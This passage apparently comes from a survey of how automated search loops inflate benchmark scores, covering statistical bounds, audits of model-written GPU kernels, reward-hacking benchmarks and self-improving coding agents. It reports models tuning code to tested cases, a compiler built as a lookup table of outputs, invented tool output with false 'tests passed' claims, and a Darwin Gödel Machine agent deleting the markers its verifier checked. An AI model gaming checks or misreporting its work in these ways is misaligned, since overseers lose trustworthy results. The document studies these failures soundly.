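### A limit on the inflation

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves a limit on how far this can go. It applies when the score is an average over test cases drawn independently at random. A candidate's true score is its average over all the cases that could have come up. With probability at least 1 − *β*, no candidate in the run has a measured score more than *r* above its true score, where

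*r* = *B* √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / (2*N*) )

- *B* is the range of possible scores on one test case, such as 1 if they run from 0 to 1.
- *k* is the *leakage*, the total number of bits of feedback that the proposer could receive. One yes-or-no decision is one bit.
- *N* is the number of test cases.
- *β* is the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails, such as 0.05.

The proof considers every candidate that the proposer could possibly submit:

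1. Fix any random choices that the proposer makes. The first candidate is then fixed too. After one bit of feedback there are two possible next candidates, after two bits there are four, and so on. These possibilities form a tree with at most 2^(*k*+1) candidates, including the starting program. The whole tree is fixed before anyone draws the test cases.
2. For any single candidate in the tree, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a lucky score. The chance that the measured score exceeds the true score by more than *r* is at most exp(−2*Nr*²/*B*²).
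3. The chance that this happens to at least one candidate in the tree is at most 2^(*k*+1) times as large. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *r* gives the formula.
4. The actual run follows one path through the tree, so the guarantee covers every candidate in it.

The argument holds whatever the proposer's strategy or intentions. Gallego presents it as a simple case of existing results, including those of Dwork and colleagues, and has checked the proof by computer.

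In Gallego's main example, a loop runs for ten rounds on three test configurations and reveals only whether each candidate beat the incumbent. With *k* = 10, *N* = 3 and *β* = 0.05, the error bound *r* is about 1.33*B*. No score can be wrong by more than its full range, *B*, so this bound guarantees nothing. Lowering *r* to 0.1*B* would take about 530 configurations.

| Feedback to the proposer | Bits | *r* with 3 configurations | Configurations needed for *r* = 0.1*B* |
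|---|---|---|---|
| None (one program, fixed in advance) | 0 | 0.71*B* | About 150 |
| 10 yes-or-no decisions | 10 | 1.33*B* | About 530 |
| 100 yes-or-no decisions | 100 | 3.49*B* | About 3,650 |
| 10 rounds with three exact measurements each | 1,920 | 14.9*B* | About 67,000 |

The first row uses only Hoeffding's inequality and shows that three configurations are too few even without feedback. The last row counts 64 bits for every number the proposer receives, which is the most the number could carry. A real proposer would probably learn much less from it.

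### An attack that comes close to the limit

Gallego also constructs a proposer that inflates its score at the same rate, up to a constant factor, so no proof could make *r* much smaller in general. The attack relies on *fingerprinting*, in which a program detects the kind of test it is running on and changes its behaviour.

Suppose each test is a list whose length is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 12, and that a program can be made faster on some lengths by making it slower on others. By chance, a set of 48 tests will contain more lists of some lengths than of others. The proposer can find out which lengths are more common by dividing the lengths into pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on).

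For the first pair, the proposer submits a program that is faster than a neutral program on length 1 and slower by the same amount on length 2. If the loop reports that this program scores at least as well as the neutral one, length 1 is at least as common as length 2 in the tests. After six such comparisons, the proposer writes a final program that is fast on the more common length in each pair and slow on the other. Its true score equals the neutral program's, because all lengths are equally likely in general. But its measured score is higher, because the tests contain more of the lengths on which it is fast.

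If *N* tests fall into *m* equally likely groups, and programs can raise or lower their score on each group by *σ*, the final score is on average at least (*σ*/8)√(*m*/*N*) too high. With 48 tests, 12 groups and *σ* equal to half the score range, this lower bound is about 3 points on a scale of 100. The inflation was about 14 points in Gallego's simulation, with only six bits of feedback. The attack uses one bit for every two groups, so the inflation grows with √(*k*/*N*), where *k* is the number of bits, as *r* does.

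The attack works only if programs can tell the groups apart. They often can, because their input includes each task's size and other settings. The attack also compares every program with the same neutral program, whereas a single-incumbent loop compares each program with an incumbent that changes. This difference matters little if the loop reports scores, since the proposer can use them to work out how each program compares with the neutral one.

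### Tests that nobody can list in advance

A program can treat particular tests specially only if the proposer can specify them. Gallego shows that if a program singles out at most *L* values, and the most likely value has probability *μ*, the expected inflation is at most 2*σL*√(*μ*/*N*). This bound is close to zero when there are many possible values and none is likely.

For example, a cryptographic routine may work with numbers up to a fixed modulus. Only a handful of moduli are in standard use, so a proposer can write a separate branch for each. If the tests vary the size of the task across about 100,000 possible values, few of the sizes written into a program will come up. With 2,048 tests and 128 such sizes, the expected inflation is at most 0.018*σ*. In simulation, the original attack with 128 groups reaches about 0.14*σ*.

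This protection works only against programs that name individual values. A program can revive the original attack by dividing the sizes into a few wide ranges and treating each range differently. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, naming individual values produced only about 2 percent as much inflation as dividing them into ranges.

### Revealing less about the tests

The formula for *r* suggests that using more tests or revealing less about them makes a score more trustworthy. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to reveal less. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they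 differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering questions.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the true 50 percent. Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold than their proof requires, so the proof does not cover this result. In theory, the number of questions that Thresholdout can answer from one held-out set grows exponentially with the set's size, as long as few of the answers reveal overfitting.

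*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where entrants can submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule is to publish a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and to round it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, an entrant can see at most about a hundred improvements, however many entries they submit.

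On an ordinary leaderboard, an entrant can submit random guesses, keep those that score better than chance, and combine them by majority vote. This inflates the combined entry's score by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of submissions. On the Ladder leaderboard, the worst-case error grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the square root by ten but only doubles the logarithm.

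The same reasoning applies to a loop that accepts few candidates. In the two-day autoresearch run described earlier, 20 of 700 experiments improved the score. Seven hundred keep-or-discard decisions could carry 700 bits, and *r* = 0.1*B* would then take about 24,400 test cases. But if the loop allows at most 20 acceptances, the tree in the proof has only about 2¹³³ candidates, and about 4,700 test cases are enough. This assumes that the proposer sees only the decisions, whereas the autoresearch agent also sees each experiment's measured result.

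Running several searches on the same tests weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A team that runs ten loops on one test set and keeps the best result is in a similar position to an entrant with ten accounts.

Hiding results can also leave the proposer without guidance, as it did in the search for mimetic operators. A loop can reduce this conflict by giving the proposer full results on one set of tests and keeping a second set for occasional yes-or-no checks.

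### What the bounds do not predict about real runs

A score with a large *r* has no guarantee, but it may still be accurate. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions and 3,600 test cases for the public leaderboard. Even if each submission had revealed only one bit, *r* would have been about 0.42*B*. Yet the leading entries' public and private scores differed by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse often does little harm because people mostly check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one, and so behave much as if the Ladder were in place.

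The bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample, but many loops use a few fixed, hand-picked configurations. A program can then recognise each one exactly, so the inflation can be as large as the score range allows.

The bound also doesn't show whether the score measures the intended goal. The "true score" in the formula is the average that the same verifier would give over all possible test cases. CacheCraft's faulty programs would have scored just as well on a million new questions, because the verifier never counted the tokens they kept. More test cases would have made the estimate of that average more precise without correcting the omission.

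In Gallego's experiments with programs for graphics processors, the proposer received exact measurements from about three configurations per task, so *r* was at least 15 times the score range. Even so, 37 of the 53 programs that improved during the search also improved on a configuration the search had never used. The formula gives the same *r* for all 53, so telling the 37 that transferred from the 16 that did not required running the programs and reading their code.

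## Programs tuned to the tests they are selected on

A program can do well on its tests and badly elsewhere even if nobody designed it that way. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected early examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. One comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time.

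Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to keep this advantage from interfering with his study of how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. He therefore paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise.

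The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the screening and then multiplied quickly in the main environment. Random mutation was enough to produce this fingerprinting.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the screening. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

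### How winning programs favour the tested cases

Loops with language models produce similar results. In 2026, Gallego audited graphics processor programs that Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote for 22 tasks. Each task required a fast program in Metal, Apple's language for these processors. Ten tasks are scientific calculations from Gallego's *Metal-Sci* (2026), and twelve are cryptographic.

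For each task and model, a loop with a single incumbent usually ran for 10 to 15 rounds. It tested every candidate on three configurations, such as three problem sizes. A candidate replaced the incumbent only if its outputs were correct on all three and its score was higher. The score was the geometric mean of the three speeds, each as a fraction of the most the chip could achieve. After the search ended, Gallego ran the final incumbent on a fourth configuration that had been hidden until then. This configuration had a new size, a new mathematical setting or differently distributed data, depending on the task.

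The task descriptions required programs to work for any configuration, and the models were not prompted to game the tests. Every winner did its task correctly on the tested configurations, unlike CacheCraft's faulty programs.

Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a program that ran at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting program in the tests. Sixteen of these 53 programs, or 30 percent, did not reach that speed-up on the hidden configuration. Ten were slower there than the starting program, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong answers.

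| What happened | Wins | Example | Speed-up in tests | Speed-up on hidden configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tuned the tested case and neglected others | 9 | Opus, polynomial sums | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Code that no test ran gave wrong answers | 2 | Gemini, table lookups | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| The method suited only the tested data or sizes | 3 | Gemini, grouping points | 6.87 | 1.02 |
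| The hidden configuration left no room for improvement | 2 | Opus, wave simulation | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| The task description revealed the hidden configuration | 4, not among the 16 | GPT-5.5, number transform | 3.92 | 4.08 |

The 8.14-fold gain was on a step in cryptographic proofs that sums products of polynomials. Every test used two polynomials, while the hidden configuration used three and a different number system. In the fourth round, Opus added a heavily optimized routine for two polynomials, which it described as "the benchmark case". Any other number of polynomials went to a general routine that no test ran, and the program ended up slower on the hidden configuration than before the search. The task description forbade fixing settings such as the number of polynomials at compile time. The winning program complied because it read the number at run time and then chose a routine.

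GPT-5.5 did something similar with a Fourier transform. Its program ran at 2.95 times the original speed on the tested sizes but fell back on a much slower method for untested ones. On the hidden size, it ran at 0.23 times the original speed.

This kind of tuning is not always visible in the code. In a multiplication task, Opus rewrote a shared subroutine to use a small table. The tested configurations use the subroutine three times in each thread, and the program ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The hidden configuration uses it 15 times, and that many tables no longer fit in the processor's fastest memory, so the speed dropped to 0.34 times the original. A better solution existed. Gemini's program for the same task ran 3.44 times as fast as the original in the tests and 4.13 times as fast on the hidden configuration.

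The wrong answers look more like ordinary bugs. One task can use either of two number systems, but the tests used only one. Gemini wrote code for both and got a constant for the untested system wrong by 5 in about 9 billion. The gate's tests never ran the faulty code, so they could not detect the error. GPT-5.5 got the constant right, and its program was 46.0 times as fast in the tests and 27.2 times as fast on the hidden configuration.

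A program can also depend on patterns in the test data without checking which test it is running. One task was to sort points into groups and add up each group. In the tests, the points were spread evenly across the groups, but in the hidden configuration about 38 percent of them went into one group. Gemini and Opus had chosen different methods that both relied on an even spread. Gemini's gain shrank from 6.87 to 1.02 times and Opus's from 8.36 to 1.18 times, which still counted as a success. Lehman and colleagues describe an older case in which neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks evolved to eat every other object, whatever it was.

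Two of the 16 failures involved no tuning to the tests. Opus made a wave simulation 1.26 times as fast, and the gain came from the smallest grid. On the hidden grid, the starting program already ran at 97 percent of the chip's limit, so no program could have been much faster.

Writing special code for common cases is also normal engineering. Someone who only needs two polynomials would welcome the eightfold speed-up and not care how the program performs on three. In a hashing task, Opus wrote equally tuned code for each of the three sizes in the description, and the program kept a small gain on the hidden size. Gallego therefore objects to special code only when the other cases are neglected. The gate encourages that neglect because work on an untested case cannot raise the score.

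### When the description gives away the hidden test

The 30 percent excludes four programs that passed the held-out check because three of the cryptographic task descriptions revealed the hidden configuration by mistake. One description gave the modulus, a number that sets the arithmetic, as "3329 or 8380417", although every test used 3329. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each value. Its program was 3.92 times as fast in the tests and 4.08 times as fast on the hidden configuration, but these results don't measure its speed for a modulus the description did not mention.

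Gallego then reran all three models on these tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with the revealing details removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning programs contained code written for the hidden configuration. This code disappeared in all four cases when the details were removed. One other program, written by GPT-5.5, covered its hidden configuration without the description revealing it. The program included a hash length that is common in published standards, but GPT-5.5 tuned all the lengths and the gain carried over.

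The overall pass rate on the hidden configurations did not fall when the details were gone. It was seven of nine with them and eight of nine without. Results for the modulus task went both ways:

| Model | Hidden speed-up, details disclosed | Hidden speed-up, details removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Gallego takes GPT-5.5's drop as evidence that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise. This is plausible, because the program no longer had a routine for the second modulus. But the other two models improved by at least as much without the details, and each condition was run only once, so chance could explain all three changes. The experiment is better evidence of what caused the special code than of how much the disclosure inflated the results.

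### How firm the 30 percent is

All runs used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, with one run for each task and model. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 20 to 44 percent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the three models worked on the same tasks.

Repeated runs often turned out differently. Opus and Gemini both passed the hidden test on the modulus task in the original audit, but both failed it in the later experiment when given the same description. Gallego also repeated three of Opus's other runs. The polynomial program again improved in the tests (5.3 times) and got worse on the hidden configuration (0.89 times), but this time Opus had neglected the untested number system instead of the untested number of polynomials. In the multiplication task, none of the ten new candidates beat the starting program, so there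 was no gain to examine. The hash-chain program kept its full gain in both runs.

Some of the smaller losses may be timing noise. Gallego reports in *Metal-Sci* that speeds on a hidden size could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the processor's temperature and cache contents. Measuring all the programs in one session reduces this variation. Even so, two heat simulations that matched the starting program's speed in the tests ran at 0.82 and 0.86 times its speed on the hidden size. The audit attributes such differences to noise, so results like 0.94 and 0.97 are weak evidence of tuning, though noise cannot plausibly explain 0.23 or 0.34.

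A language model classified the failures, and Gallego reviewed its decisions. A second model, without access to the first one's answers, agreed on the type of failure in 15 of 21 cases and on whether the program had gamed the tests in 18.

### Does a lost gain mean gaming?

Reading every winning program takes time, so larger studies have counted lost gains instead. One is *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR. It reports 100-step searches with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks from two benchmarks, with three trials for each set-up.

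| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 operations from neural networks | 10 problems such as scheduling and packing |
| Visible score | Speed of the operation alone | Result on a limited set of test cases |
| Hidden score | Speed of training a whole model that uses the operation | Result on the full set of test cases |
| Visible gain without a hidden gain | 73.8% of runs | 46.8% of runs |

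The paper counts every run in the last row as reward hacking, including those whose program fails in the hidden evaluation. It mentions real exploits, such as programs that switch off the gradients a model needs for training. But its definition uses only the two scores, so it cannot distinguish gaming from an ordinary failure to generalise.

On KernelBench, a real improvement can easily meet the definition of reward hacking. If an operation takes up 1 percent of training time and a new program makes it twice as fast, training becomes about 0.5 percent faster, which random variation in timing can hide. Because the dividing line is a speed-up of exactly 1.0, a gain hidden this way has almost an even chance of counting as reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, selecting the program with the best score on a limited set of cases favors lucky scores (the winner's curse), so gains can shrink on other cases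 even without tuning. Programs tuned to the limited set would also lose their gains, but the rate alone does not show how many there were.

The paper also reports that the problem on KernelBench grew during the search, from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The abstract describes these figures as rates of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a hidden gain. The main text's description is more consistent with the 73.8 percent rate of reward hacking across all runs.

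We would expect some growth under either interpretation, because a run cannot lose a gain before it has one, and more runs have a visible gain after 100 steps than after 10. The authors suggest that most legitimate gains come early and that later steps increasingly favour exploits. Confirming this would require examining the programs accepted late in the search.

### Asking the model to check itself

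The same study tested whether a model can detect that its search is exploiting the benchmark. At certain points, the model reviewed the earlier programs, edits and scores and judged whether this was happening. If it judged that it was, later prompts included the warning, but the gate stayed the same.

| When the model reviewed the search | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
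|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, two of the settings lowered the rate by 17 and 19 points. The apparent benefit of reviewing 15 percent of steps may partly be chance, since it is hard to see why that would help when reviewing 10 or 20 percent does not. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures are especially uncertain because they cover only ten problems. For example, Gemini's rate without reviews was 43.3 percent, plus or minus 19.3 points.

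### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, is a benchmark of larger programs. Coding agents write 30 programs from a specification and some starter code. The smallest is a parser for the data format JSON, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test can use all three in one query. The benchmark's main measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

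In about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model and search method they used. Their pass rates on the hidden tests were often much lower, especially for weaker models and larger programs. The gap between the two rates at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

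Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and hidden test scores as a sign of gaming. This is certainly right for one C compiler written by the coding agent Codex. The program contained a 2,900-line table of stored outputs covering every visible test program, and it did not compile anything. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search ranked the table above the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

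Such exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. The gap might not even result from selecting on the visible tests, since an unfinished program usually does worse on harder tests however it was produced.

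A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a different set of tests, gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be without such selection. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which the tests used to develop it had never covered. Half of the hidden tests came from the suite that Claude had used, so the gap might have been larger on unfamiliar tests. Agents that wrote a compiler for SpecBench with one of the search methods had a median gap of 55 points. Tuning may explain some of that difference, but the supervised compiler was also a much more complete program.

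Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. For the database, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points, so the agents could make the features work together when the visible tests checked for this. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other programs it hardly changed. In those cases, task difficulty probably explains more of the gap than the choice of visible tests.

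### Hidden tests of the same kind

If a gain disappears on hidden tests that come from the same collection as the visible ones, it is less likely that the hidden tests were simply harder. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other AI agents, compares scores on visible and hidden tests from the same collection. In five of its 25 tasks, a coding agent improves a working agent over up to five rounds, and the version with the highest score on the visible tests is selected. Five models tried each of these tasks.

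The winning versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible tests but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In nine of the 25 runs, the visible score rose while the hidden score fell.

Luck accounts for some of the difference. In 19 runs, the winner solved at most one more visible test than the runner-up, and in eight of them the two tied. Scores also varied a lot between measurements of the same agent. On PinchBench, a set of office and research tasks, the starting agent's score had a standard deviation of 20.8 points.

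In 14 of the 25 runs, Wang and colleagues also found versions tuned to the kinds of task in the visible tests. For PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for these kinds of task and used keywords to choose between them. This raised the score on the visible tests by 59.4 points but lowered the score on the hidden tests by 15.1.

Ten other tasks require a complete agent, built from a written description and two visible examples. The benchmark takes whatever the coding agent has produced at the end, without selecting between versions. In 11 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 on the visible examples, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them, written by Qwen3.6, was supposed to analyse databases. Its code matched phrases from the two examples to ready-made queries and failed on all six hidden cases.

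Many other agents did not work. Across the ten tasks, 58 percent of the recorded attempts at hidden cases produced no valid result, nearly all because the agent crashed or ran out of time. The visible examples helped more than they hurt overall. In a separate experiment, agents for translating scientific PDFs scored 0 on the hidden cases when the coding agent had no examples and 34.3 when it had two. For agents that turn documents into slides, the score rose from 4.2 to 33.5.

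### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Study | What it measures | Hidden test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Share of 53 wins with a hidden speed-up below 1.05 | One new configuration | 30% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Share of all runs with a visible gain and no hidden gain | Training a whole model, or a larger set of cases | 73.8% and 46.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Combinations of features | Up to 100 points |
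| Wang and colleagues | Average gain in 25 improvement runs | Other tasks from the same collection | 13.1 points visible, 1.8 hidden |

The definition alone can change a rate considerably. Under the workshop paper's rule, a hidden speed-up only has to exceed 1.0, which would lower Gallego's count from 16 to 13 of the 53 wins. Those 13 would include the wave simulation, which was not tuned to its tests, and omit Gemini's program for grouping points, which was tuned to its tests. The same rule would count 9 to 12 of AgentSWE's 25 improvement runs (36 to 48 percent), depending on whether three runs with unchanged hidden scores had gained on the visible tests.

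The studies also calculate their rates from different totals. Gallego leaves out runs that failed to improve the visible score, while the workshop paper includes them, which lowers its rate. The searches ranged from five rounds to 100 steps and used different models. Most importantly, some hidden tests differed more from the visible ones than others did. Some involved training a whole model, which depends on much more than the speed of one operation, while others used a new problem size, which may change very little. The private contest tests in Pelleriti and colleagues' study are another kind of hidden test.

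A low hidden score also doesn't show whether selection caused it or whether the rejected programs would have done just as badly. Gallego came closest to answering this by measuring, after the search, the hidden score of each successive incumbent in three runs. The visible and hidden scores moved together until the loop accepted an edit that favoured the tested configurations. After that, the visible score kept rising, but on the hidden configuration the program became slower than the starting one or gave wrong answers.

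## Loops that change their own generator

In the loops described so far, the proposer stays the same throughout. When Opus tuned a program to sums of two polynomials, the damage was limited to that program, and the next task began with an unchanged model. Other loops make accepted candidates part of the proposer. An accepted candidate may be the code of an AI agent that edits itself, or it may become training data for the language model that writes the programs.

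When a loop can change its own generator, a candidate's task performance matters, and so does the quality of the candidates it goes on to write. Most gates measure only task performance. Falsely accepting a bad edit to the proposer can also do more harm than accepting a bad edit to a sorting function, because it can make every later proposal worse, including attempts to repair the proposer.

### A proof before every change

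Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program itself and its environment. They also define utility, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works as follows:

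1. The proof searcher generates replacement programs, each with an attempted proof.
2. The proof has to show that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than leaving the current program as it is.
3. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches. The replacement may change everything, including the proof searcher.

Unlike the single-incumbent loop's gate, this gate is not greedy. Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so the value of keeping it already counts any better replacement the search might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting for a later replacement is not worthwhile.

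The machine will miss some real improvements. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and some of these could be about useful rewrites. A machine with limited time also misses every improvement whose proof takes too long to find. In Moser and colleagues' terms, the gate is sound but not complete. It is sound only for the utility function in its axioms, which, like any other specification, can differ from the intended goal.

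### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score. They argue that proofs are impossible in practice because the value of a change, such as a new testing tool, depends on the language model and the task. Their system evolves a coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Improving such an agent is itself a coding task, so they assume that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks is also better at improving itself.

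The archive starts with one agent. Each iteration adds at most one more:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance, and having many working children lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two attempts another 140.
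5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The gate in step 5 is lenient, and scores mainly affect the choice of parents. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a single-incumbent loop would have discarded both ancestors.

Each run lasted 80 iterations, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The language model and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, so only the agents' code changed. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and for replacing a specific passage instead of overwriting the whole file. Some also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best.

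Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages:

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| All of Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with a different model, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
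| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the tasks used in the search but 16.5 on the full benchmark, so selection had inflated the score. The other tests suggest that much of the improvement was real and not specific to one model or benchmark, although the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

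These figures measure skill at coding, not at writing better agents. Evidence of the latter skill comes from comparing the full system with a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. A version without an archive, which always modified its latest working agent, also did worse than the full system.

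The system depends on coding skill and self-modification skill rising together. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends it to tasks other than coding, where a better score is weaker evidence that an agent has become better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* therefore also lets agents edit the procedure that proposes changes.

### A perfect score without a repair

When its input is very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes writes text that looks like a command and its output, without running anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by project partner Sakana AI, the invented results stay in the agent's context, and the agent then treats its changes as tested.

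Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to see if it could stop the model from imitating tool calls. The agent's code added markers to its log whenever the agent actually used a tool. The verifier searched the model's own text for these markers, since finding one there would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Scores were averaged over three SWE-bench tasks, and the maximum was 2.

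One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, and the search had tried measures such as deleting invented tool output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the verifier could not detect the tool calls that the model still tended to invent.

The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agent, and report that gaming was more common when the functions were visible. But the scoring functions relied on markers written by the agent's own code, and no check confirmed that the markers were still there. This agent removed the evidence that the verifier needed, unlike CacheCraft's faulty programs, which exploited something the verifier did not measure. The researchers noticed the removal because the archive records every edit in an agent's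 ancestry.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a greedier loop. It also stores every version of the agent, but the best version so far always writes the next one. "Best" means the highest utility:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Cost and time are per problem, and neither term can fall below zero. If the agent runs out of time, the loop halves the utility.

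An agent that solves half its problems, at $2 and 120 seconds each, scores 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. But one that gives up immediately on every problem scores nearly 0.50, since it uses almost no time or money. None of the reported agents did this, but one that did could score highest under this formula if the others were slow and expensive.

Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17 to 53 percent. It reached 47 percent in round 9, fell to 27 percent in round 13, and peaked in round 14. The bad version in round 13 did little lasting harm because the loop went back to the best earlier agent. With only 50 tasks, random error alone has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and 53 percent is the highest of 16 measurements. The true rate was therefore probably somewhat lower, although luck cannot explain most of the 36-point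 gain.

Other gains were smaller. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the agent's score rose from 65 to 71 percent. In a separate run on difficult mathematics and science questions, the agent hardly improved. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87 and 79 percent on the two question sets by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76 percent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

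### Judging an agent by its descendants

Both loops prefer parents with high scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested whether such parents have better descendants. For each agent in completed search trees, they compared the score used to guide the search with the best score among the agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.27 and 0.38. An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts how well its descendants will perform.

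Wang and colleagues propose judging an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's *clade-metaproductivity* is the expected utility of the agent that the system would choose from its clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

estimate = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade

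For example, suppose two agents have taken 20 tests each, and their children have taken 40:

| | Agent's own tests | Children's tests | Estimate for the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 30 / 60 = 0.50 |
| Agent B | 9 of 20 | 27 of 40 | 36 / 60 = 0.60 |

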